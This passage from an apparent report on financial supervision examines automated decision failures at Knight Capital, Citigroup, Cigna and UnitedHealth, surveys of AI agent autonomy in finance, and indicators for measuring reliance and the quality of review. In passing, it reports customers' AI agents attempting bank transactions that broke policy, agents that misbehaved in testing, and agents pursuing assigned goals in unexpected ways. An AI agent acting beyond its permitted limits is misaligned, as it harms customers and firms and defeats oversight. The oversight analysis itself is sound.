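The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the failure. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

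In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and, without its counter, kept sending orders long after customers had received their shares.

Because of a fault, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while filling 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

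Staff had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building. Their screen did not show the limits and lagged during heavy trading, and they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

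Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the position was building up, but no software enforced it. If the position grew at a steady rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

The SEC (2013) found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

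Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data for real trading after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. Its compliance review had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal that a control was missing from SMARS.

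### Citigroup's London trading error, May 2022

At Citigroup's London-based trading company, a trader chose what to sell and software carried out the sale. An order-entry system checked the trade, and a second system divided it into small pieces and sold them over the day. The trader had to confirm the order before it went ahead (a "human in the loop", in AI terms), and two teams were supposed to monitor the sales as they happened (humans "on the loop").

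On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. The trader checked the order in a field that normally shows the value, but a data feed was down and the system had used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

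A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One warning was that the system could not calculate the total value. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. A second pop-up showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Share orders affected | Value |
|---|---|---|
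| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| The order-entry system blocked part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused part of the rest | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended more during the sale | 242 | $163bn |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken order by value, but the monitoring teams stopped none of it. One team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read news services to find out why. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after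 the order had been cancelled.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk system showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares instead of the expected positive position. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. The sale had lasted about 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale.

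The FCA found that a hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in the turbulent markets of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

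The Prudential Regulation Authority added that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but had not tested how an order passed through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly told the company that its trading controls were poor. Citigroup settled with both regulators and paid fines of £27.8 million and £33.9 million, which together exceeded the trading loss.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether some treatments are medically necessary. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The company has also said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit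 accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

Cigna's medical directors are the doctors who could intervene. The plaintiffs allege that these doctors instead used PxDx to deny claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. They also allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna denies this.

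If the plaintiffs' figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on those denials. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. A medical director who wanted to review every case properly would have needed many more colleagues.

Nobody has established how many of the denials were wrong or how much they cost patients. Few patients may have found out whether their own denial was wrong. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denied claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals.

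A federal judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in March 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) contains one finding based on evidence, which favours Cigna. The claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Patients may not know how an insurer reached a denial, and these three had apparently assumed, incorrectly, that Cigna used PxDx to deny their claims.

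The judge also dismissed all the plaintiffs' direct claims for benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments, but he let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that it complied with plans requiring a medical director to decide on medical necessity, since doctors used PxDx. The judge held that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so he did not rule on whether Cigna's doctors had actually let the algorithm decide.

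One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed, in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that the last two plaintiffs have until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

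### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second insurance case concerns older Americans who need nursing-facility care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth covers many of them through private Medicare plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient will need. UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims, so these people could have approved more care than the program predicted.

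In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of its doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company began using the program in July 2019, more than four years before the lawsuit.

UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to a 2024 Senate staff report cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). This is the strongest publicly available figure, and the timing is suspicious, but the figure is not a court finding about the program and does not show that the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth could also have changed its staff's instructions or incentives at the same time.

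The court has not yet decided what happened. In February 2025, a judge held that federal Medicare law overrode several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The central question is therefore whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make coverage decisions.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works, how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. Those records may show whether doctors could openly disagree with the program without harming their careers.

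There is no agreed estimate of the loss. One of the plaintiffs' measures is the amount that members overpaid for insurance that did not work as promised (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against this measure. Under the schedule in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

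### Missing review, nominal review and model error

Knight's loss happened because nobody had checked the technician's installation of the new code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Once the market had opened, nobody could review 1,500 trades a second, so only an automatic limit could have acted fast enough to keep the loss small.

Citigroup reviewed the order in name only. The trader looked at two warning screens and approved an order more than 3,000 times larger than intended. Automation bias may have contributed, because the trader trusted a field that happened to show the expected number. But the design of the screens made careful review unlikely. Reading the 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes, whereas overriding them took one click.

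The allegations against Cigna also describe review in name only, but as a routine practice rather than a lapse, and on a far larger scale. A doctor who signs a batch of files without opening them would probably fail the British test of meaningful human involvement. The UnitedHealth case may also involve review in name only, but the court must first establish what staff did with the program's estimates.

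No regulator or court has found that a model's predictions were wrong in any of the four cases. Knight's problem was defective code and a botched installation. Citigroup's selling algorithm performed as the company expected and limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day. The accuracy of nH Predict could matter, but the court refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the program's data, rules and source code because it found them irrelevant to the contract claims. Either side could therefore win without anyone measuring how often the program is wrong.

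The cases also differ in who lost money. Knight and Citigroup lost their own money and noticed within the hour. A health insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money, so its accounts show no sign of the error. The cost falls on patients, who have to notice the error and then appeal or find a lawyer. That helps explain how a practice like the one alleged at Cigna could continue for years.

These cases show how failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. They became public because the losses were huge or because patients sued. If a bank's software wrongly paid out £50,000 and staff corrected it within days, the public would probably never hear about it. The official accounts also omit the many times a trader read a warning and cancelled the order.

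### The missing agent case

None of the four cases involved an AI agent. No financial firm, regulator or major news organisation appears to have publicly reported in 2025 or 2026 that an agent run by a bank, insurer or payment firm acted wrongly in live business. The life insurer's agents described earlier misbehaved during testing.

The closest incident is from October 2026, when American banks detected customers' personal AI agents inside their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some of them attempted transactions that broke the banks' policies. The banks had neither chosen nor tested these agents, so this was not a failure of a bank's own agent, but it shows that a bank can be exposed to agents missing from its model inventory.

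The absence of reported failures is only weak evidence that banks' own agents are safe. Few firms have given agents broad autonomy, so there have been few opportunities for a major failure. Public accounts also appear late. The SEC published its findings on Knight 14 months after the event, and the British regulators published theirs on Citigroup after two years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice also describes a smaller trading error that lost Citigroup $2.7 million in May 2018, six years before the notice appeared. A similar loss caused by an agent today might not appear in an official document until the 2030s, if at all.

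Banks may not notice some failures. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can pursue its assigned goal in an unexpected way and create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time. Even when a bank does find a mistake, it may record it as an ordinary payment error or a bad loan, without mentioning an agent. The lack of reported failures cannot set an upper limit on how often agents fail without a count of how many agent decisions banks and insurers have checked.

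## Surveys of how far institutions automate decisions

Surveys are the closest available substitute for a count of the agent decisions that banks and insurers have checked. Firms describe their own use of AI, and the results are percentages of firms or of AI systems, not of decisions, so similar percentages can mean quite different things. The best-known figure, that 2% of British firms give agents broad autonomy, is a poor guide to how much those firms automate.

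### AI agents at British firms

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies sent 196 responses, and 105 of these firms completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about agents. Of the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to do so within 12 months, according to DIGIT. The number of firms at each degree of automation follows from the percentages:

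| Degree of automation | Share of firms with such agents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 |
| Constrained execution | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have agents at several degrees. Some of the 98% of firms outside the last row also let agents act without a person's approval. Under constrained execution, an agent acts without anyone reviewing the case, as long as it stays within its rules. At least 46% of the firms therefore let an agent take some actions unreviewed, and the share could be as high as 70% if no firm reported more than one of the last three degrees.

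Most of those actions are probably minor. The most common agents supported general office work or wrote code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

These questions covered only agents. A bank that has used a scorecard to approve credit card applications automatically since the 1990s could truthfully answer that no agent approves customer outcomes. The 9% is therefore evidence that firms are cautious about a new technology, but it does not show that people still make most lending decisions.

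The small sample also makes the lowest figures imprecise. If the 105 firms were a random sample of a large industry, finding two with broad autonomy would be consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to 7%. Another 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full survey. If none of those 91 had agents, 43% of all respondents would have them instead of 80%, and if all of them did, 89% would. Neither extreme is likely, but firms that are actively working with agents may be more willing to answer detailed questions about them.

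### Controls and suppliers

Firms were much more likely to have rules for AI than to check how it performs. In the full survey, 94% reported firm-wide policies, standards or principles for AI. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which usually means checking whether a system reveals confidential data. At least four firms in ten therefore had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring, though some of them may monitor AI under general procedures that they did not mention.

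Only monitoring or a new review would catch a fault introduced by a supplier's automatic update, so the gap matters more for agents than for a scorecard that the bank built and rarely changes.

Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material, suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%. Firms may be buying more of the systems that matter most to them, though the two surveys covered different firms.

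In the survey, only 24% of firms said they deeply understood their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Financial Times reporting. About a third (34%) said limited transparency constrained their use of suppliers' AI. When a firm that relies on such assurances reports how autonomous a bought system is, it may be repeating what the supplier told it.

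### Two figures of 2%

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 118 firms described their AI uses, such as a fraud detection system or a tool for pricing car insurance. Of these uses, 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous.

This 2% is a share of AI uses of every kind, while the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms that have a particular kind of agent, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed. Suppose 100 firms have 20 AI uses each, and 40 of these 2,000 uses, or 2%, are fully autonomous. Two firms could have all 40, or 40 firms could have one each, so the share of firms with a fully autonomous use could be anything from 2% to 40%.

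The surveys also cover different technology. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which accounted for 32% of uses. This method combines many small decision trees and is popular for credit scoring and fraud detection. A gradient boosting model can decide thousands of cases an hour without being an agent, so a bank could have counted it as fully autonomous in 2024 and left it out of its answers about agents in 2026.

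Counting uses also gives large firms more influence on the percentages. In 2024 the median respondent had nine AI uses and the median large international bank had 49, so that bank affected the percentages more than five times as much. In the 2026 questions on agents, each firm counted once.

Another figure from 2024 is ambiguous. The Bank wrote that 55% of uses had some automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". This means that about 13% of all uses were semi-autonomous if "those" refers to the automated uses, or 24% if it refers to all uses. The accompanying chart's title refers to uses, but its caption describes the figures as percentages of firms.

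On either reading, more than 2% of uses produced fully automated decisions. The Bank defined semi-autonomous systems as ones that make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to involve people when a decision is critical or ambiguous. A lending system that approves clear cases and refers doubtful ones to an officer would fit this definition. Dana's application, with its inflated income and low estimated risk, would have counted as a clear case.

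The share of firms using AI at all is somewhat easier to compare. It rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparisons.

### Cambridge's global survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were adopting agentic AI, which the report's glossary defines as autonomous, multi-step AI systems that can carry out complex workflows "without continuous human intervention".

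More than half of these adopters were still running pilots. Only 23% of all the firms had moved beyond that stage, and that figure is the better starting point for estimating how many firms depend on agents in daily business. It is hard to compare with the British 80%, mainly because the definitions differ. An agent that gathers documents and recommends a decision clearly counts as decision support in the British survey, but firms could reasonably disagree about whether it fits Cambridge's definition. The British survey is also more recent, and adoption has probably grown between the two.

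The glossary distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from AI that only recommends an action to AI that operates with full autonomy, but the 52% figure does not separate them. An insurer whose agent drafts claim decisions for a handler to approve and one whose agent pays claims by itself would both count as adopters.

Of the 352 respondents to the Cambridge survey, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, yet each response counts equally. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, so the overall figure would stay between those values whatever the mix of the two groups. Self-selection is a more serious problem. The researchers distributed the survey through partner organisations, direct outreach and LinkedIn, and they acknowledge that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond.

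The same survey hints that institutions worry about becoming dependent on automation. In it, 55% of firms named loss of human oversight among the main risks, compared with 42% of regulators. The report also describes "collective forgetting", in which an organisation loses the knowledge needed to carry out a process manually. The car lenders had this problem when the pandemic began and they had no underwriters to turn to. The survey answers do not show, however, how many firms could still process their loans or claims by hand.

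### A different scale for agents

Surveys that use the same words may measure different things. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments*, 62% of respondents said their organisation used AI agents. Of those organisations, 55% had "limited autonomy", with active human oversight, 33% had "conditional autonomy", and 5% had "high autonomy", in which the AI takes critical actions by itself.

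The 5% refers only to organisations that already use agents. As a share of all respondents, it is about 3%, close to the British 2%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the British definition of broad autonomy does not require the actions to be critical.

The term "conditional autonomy" is more misleading because the two surveys define it differently. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, it means that the AI acts alone in low-risk situations within set limits. This resembles what the British survey calls "constrained execution", which 46% of firms reported. In the British survey, conditional autonomy means that certain actions need a person's approval. The two surveys' figures for conditional autonomy, 33% and 22%, therefore measure different arrangements.

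### Insurers

In the 2024 British survey, 95% of the 19 insurers that responded used AI, the highest share of any financial sector. General insurance, which includes home and car cover, was one of the areas where firms most often rated their AI uses as highly material. In Cambridge's survey, 82 firms used AI for claims management and 66 for insurance risk and underwriting, though most of these systems were still in pilot or development.

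These numbers don't show whether a claims handler or the software makes the decision. The NAIC asks US insurers in its surveys about the level of decision-making, which comes closer to measuring the degree of automation than asking only whether they use AI. EIOPA also surveys European insurers about AI.

How an insurer reports its level of automation in a survey still depends largely on its own judgement. Suppose its software pays all claims below €500 and refers the rest to staff. The software may then decide most claims but only a small share of their total value. The insurer could reasonably describe the system as either automated or a support for staff.

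### How the definitions compare

| Survey | Unit counted | Meaning of autonomy | Sample and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | Firms with agents at each degree | How far an agent can act without a person's approval | 105 firms completed the full survey; each counts once |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | AI uses | How far a system decides alone, and whether people handle critical or ambiguous cases | 118 firms; those with more AI uses count more |
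| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | Firms piloting or using agentic AI | Multi-step work without continuous human intervention | 352 volunteer firms worldwide; each counts once, whatever its size |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations that use agents | Whether the AI acts alone, and how risky or critical the actions are | Respondents answering for their organisations |

None of the figures in the table is a count of decisions. The 2024 survey comes closest to showing how much depends on each system, because firms also rated the materiality of their AI uses, with 62% rated low, 22% medium and 16% high. But the published results do not break these ratings down by degree of autonomy, so the 2% of uses that are fully autonomous could be spam filters or systems that decide mortgages.

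The choice of firms to survey can affect results as much as the definitions used. In 2024, 81% of British firms using AI said they used some method to explain their models' output. In Cambridge's survey the figure was 50%, and another 23% were unsure or said the question did not apply. The questions may have been worded differently, but the British respondents were also firms supervised by the Bank or the FCA, while Cambridge's included many small fintechs around the world.

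### Doubts about claims of adoption

The journalists Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no clear way to measure the return on investment. For example, a bank could rename its old customer-service chatbot an "agent" and report that it has adopted agentic AI, without giving the software any new powers.

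The people who answer surveys may also have a stake in the result. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that people who had championed AI projects probably often completed its survey, and that they had reasons to report good financial results. The warning concerns profits, but the same people might also be too ready to count a pilot as adoption.

凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This fits the British finding that few firms expect to use agents for trading. Trades may still go through without a person approving each one, because conventional software has long sent orders to exchanges automatically, as it did at Knight Capital.

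A firm may have the opposite incentive, to understate autonomy, when its own supervisor runs the survey. Telling the Bank of England that an agent makes payments with little human involvement could prompt difficult questions, so a firm unsure how to classify an agent might choose the category that implies more human involvement. Even in the same survey, adoption figures may therefore be too high and autonomy figures too low, by unknown amounts.

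### What firms' answers leave out

A supervisor needs to know the number and value of automated decisions to tell which bank has more to lose. Suppose one bank has a broadly autonomous agent that corrects formatting errors in 50 internal documents a day, and another has an agent under constrained execution that refunds 20,000 card payments a day, averaging £30 each. Only the first bank would appear in the British survey's highest category, but the second bank's agent pays out £600,000 a day, and a fault in it could cost far more before anyone noticed.

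Firms' answers also describe how a process is supposed to work. The 2024 definition of semi-autonomous systems refers to what they are "designed to" do. A bank that designed its loan process so that officers decide after seeing a recommendation will probably report decision support, even if the officers approve every file within seconds. A bank whose officers read the statements and catch most of the model's errors would give the same answer. A survey that records only whether a human is in the loop therefore cannot settle the officials' doubts that Alexander reported.

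A third omission is AI that firms do not know they have. In 2024, firms listed "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the risks they expected to increase most over the next three years. For example, an update to claims software that an insurer has bought might add a feature that ranks claims by suspected fraud. If nobody at the insurer notices the feature, it will be missing from both the model inventory and the insurer's survey answers. Supervisors often cannot supply the missing information from their own records, because only 18% of the regulators in Cambridge's survey collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

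Firms that do not respond are the hardest to account for. They may use less AI than the respondents, which would mean the surveys overstate adoption. They may also include firms that automate many decisions but keep records too poor to answer the questions easily. The Bank and the FCA presented their 2026 results as evidence about the participating firms rather than a comprehensive assessment. A larger voluntary sample would narrow the margin of error around the 2%, but it would not remove the bias if the firms with the weakest controls still did not respond.

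## How a supervisor can measure reliance

Two institutions can give the same answers to a survey and still depend on automated decisions to very different degrees. To tell them apart, a supervisor needs to know how much each one automates, how well it checks the results, and how hard it would be to do without the automation.

| Quantity | Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| How much is automated | Automated share by count | Fully automated decisions ÷ all decisions |
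| | Automated share by value | Money at stake in fully automated decisions ÷ money at stake in all decisions |
| How well people check it | Override rate | Model outputs that reviewers change ÷ outputs they review |
| | Review time | Median time from opening a case to deciding it |
| | Seeded errors caught | Seeded errors corrected ÷ seeded errors planted |
| | Reversals on appeal | Decisions reversed ÷ decisions appealed |
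| How hard it would be to do without | Time to stop | Time from the order to stop until the last decision takes effect |
| | Manual capacity | Decisions staff could make by hand ÷ decisions the institution makes |
| | Supplier dependence | Decisions that use the largest supplier's systems ÷ all decisions |

Combining measures of reliance into one score would hide important differences. A card issuer might block payments automatically, but notice faults within minutes and have an older set of rules to fall back on. That issuer could well be less reliant than a lender whose staff sign every loan without reading it, even though the lender officially automates nothing.

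### Counting automated decisions

The automated share can differ widely by count and by value. Suppose an insurer's software settles 8,000 claims a month at an average of €200, and its staff settle 2,000 at an average of €4,000. The automated share is 80% by count but only about 17% by value. The count indicates how many customers a fault could affect, and the value indicates how much money it could cost.

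Both shares should include refusals, valued at the amount the customer asked for. Otherwise a lender could report an automated share of zero even if its software refused half of all applicants, as long as officers approved the rest. Upstart's published share, for example, leaves out refused applicants. Reporting approvals and refusals separately also helps, because wrong approvals mostly harm the lender and wrong refusals mostly harm the applicant.

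A supervisor should count a decision as automated if it takes effect without a person reviewing the case, whether or not a model produced it. This includes refunds decided by a one-line rule that is missing from the model inventory. If an employee approves 300 claims with one click, the supervisor should count all 300 as automated unless the records show that the employee opened the files.

### Measuring the quality of review

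The override rate is the easiest of the four checking indicators to collect but the hardest to interpret. In the notation used earlier, where e is the model's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers correct and f the share of right outputs that they spoil, the override rate is:

ed + (1 − e)f

A low rate can mean that the model makes few errors (small e) or that reviewers miss them (small d). A high rate can mean that reviewers catch many errors or that they wrongly change many correct outputs. A supervisor therefore cannot use the rate alone to work out how often the model errs, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they wrongly change correct outputs.

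A very short review time can show that the reviewer did not read the file, since nobody can read six months of bank statements in ten seconds. But a long review time does not prove that the reviewer read anything, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. The median review time can also look adequate when some files were decided too quickly to have been read, so a supervisor should ask for the share of cases decided within, say, ten seconds.

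Seeded errors measure d directly. For instance, a lender could plant files in which the system has counted transfers between a customer's own accounts as income, as it did in Dana's application. This works best for mistakes with a clear right answer. Errors of judgement are much harder to plant, because nobody knows in advance which borrowers will default.

Appeals provide evidence about real decisions, but only those that customers challenge. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 20 customers appeal and the insurer reverses 15 refusals. It has reversed 75% of the appealed refusals but only 0.15% of all refusals. The 15 reversals are a warning sign, but nobody knows how many of the 9,980 refusals that customers did not appeal were wrong.

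Fully automated decisions have no reviewer to test, so the institution can have independent staff re-examine a random sample of them and report the share they find wrong. It can also plant a fault in a copy of the system and measure how long the people monitoring it take to notice.

### Two lenders that review every loan

Suppose two lenders each decide 10,000 loan applications a month, and both report that people review every one. Lender A's model is more accurate. At both lenders, reviewers wrongly change 0.1% of the model's correct outputs. Each lender also plants 100 errors, which the other figures exclude.

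| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share, as reported | 0% | 0% |
| Median review time | 6 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Seeded errors caught | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong model outputs | 30 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 21 | 20 |
| Right outputs that reviewers spoil | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 19 | 190 |

Lender B makes ten times as many wrong decisions as Lender A, although their override rates are almost identical. Lender A's reviewers change few decisions because there is little to correct, while Lender B's reviewers miss most of the errors. A supervisor who saw only the override rates and the statement that people review every loan could not tell which lender to visit first.

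In practice neither lender would know how many outputs were wrong, but each can estimate the number from the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch. Lender B can re-examine its 30 overrides and would find that 20 corrected real errors. If its reviewers catch 10% of errors, those 20 imply about 200 errors, of which 180 got through. At Lender A, 21 confirmed corrections and a 70% catch rate imply about 30 errors.

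This estimate assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If Lender B's reviewers catch 10% of seeded errors but only 5% of real ones, their 20 corrections imply 400 real errors, twice the lender's estimate.

The number of seeded errors matters too. With 100 at each lender, the 95% intervals for the catch rates run from about 60% to 79% at Lender A and from 5% to 18% at Lender B, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten at each, the intervals would run from about 35% to 93% and from 0% to 45%, and the supervisor could not be sure which lender had the better reviewers.

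A supervisor can use payroll records to roughly check the reported review times. Reviewing 10,000 files a month takes 1,000 hours at six minutes each and about 22 hours at eight seconds each. If Lender B also reported six minutes per file but employed only one reviewer, the supervisor would know without opening any files that the figure was wrong.

### Measuring how hard it would be to do without

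A supervisor can best measure time to stop with a drill. A bank's written shutdown procedure may fail in practice, for example because the only person with the right password is on holiday. The drill should run until the last decision takes effect, because queued payments may still go out after someone presses the stop button. The supervisor also needs to know how long the bank takes to notice a fault, since losses build up during that time too.

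A lender can estimate its manual capacity by dividing the hours its trained staff have available by the time a decision takes without the model. If a manual decision takes 20 minutes, the 1,000 hours that Lender A's reviewers work would cover 3,000 applications, or 30% of the monthly total. Lender B's 22 hours would cover 67 applications, or less than 1%.

These estimates may be too high, because reviewers who have not decided a case alone for years will be slow at first. A lender could check this by hiding the model's output for a small sample of applications and timing how long reviewers take to decide them.

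A measure of dependence on suppliers needs to include the suppliers' own suppliers. An insurer might buy its claims software from one company and its underwriting software from another, and use each in half of its decisions. If both products run on the same language model, a fault in that model could affect every decision, even though no single contract covers more than half of them.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests counting the critical AI services that a single provider, or a group of closely connected ones, supports, and estimating the cost and time needed to switch to another provider. The FSB found little evidence that authorities examine in depth how replaceable AI services are. GFMA warned the FSB that financial institutions may have limited ability to substitute AI systems, and asked it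 to be realistic about exit plans. That is a good reason to measure switching time, because a supervisor who assumes that a bank could change supplier in a month, when it would take a year, will underestimate the bank's reliance.

### Extra indicators for agents

An agent may take 20 steps on a single application, so a supervisor who counts applications learns little about how much the agent does alone. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention. Four further indicators would help a supervisor measure reliance on such agents.

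**Actions per approval** is the number of actions an agent takes divided by the number of approvals people give. The count of actions should leave out harmless steps such as reading a file. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to reverse. The classes begin with reading and analysing data and go on to drafting, sending messages to customers, moving funds, filing reports with regulators, changing access rights and creating other agents. A supervisor could count only the classes from customer messages upwards. If an agent takes 60,000 such actions a month and staff give 15,000 approvals, the ratio is four. The ratio doesn't measure how carefully staff read what they approve, so the bank still needs to test that with seeded errors.

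**The largest action allowed without approval** should cover both the largest single action and the total an agent can do before software stops it, since many small refunds can add up to a large loss. Some limits apply to the number of actions rather than an amount in pounds, such as a cap on how many accounts an agent can freeze in an hour.

**Permissions held** is the number of systems an agent can change, compared with the number its task requires. Tools that let agents act are spreading quickly. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told insurance regulators about a UK AI Security Institute review of more than 177,000 agent tools. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than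 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers in general, not banks, but they suggest that a bank's list of permissions could soon be out of date.

**Changes since last validation** covers new versions of the language model, new tools, wider permissions, removed controls and new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. It should also cover changes to an agent's resources, because a bank could make an agent more capable without changing its model. Imsirovic described a test in which the same AI models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when testers raised their computing budget tenfold, without retraining.

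The share of actions an agent takes in a version that nobody has validated may be a better measure than a count of changes. A count gives a corrected typing error the same weight as a new payment tool. For example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, its supplier updates the model on 1 June, and the bank validates the new version on 21 June. The agent has by then taken 20,000 actions in an unvalidated version, about 5.5% of its yearly total.

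Some banks may have too many agents to measure one at a time. BNY has reported that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the limits that the platform's software places on every agent. A supervisor could then ask for one figure for the whole platform, the largest payment that any agent can make without approval.

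### Inventories and the NAIC's tool

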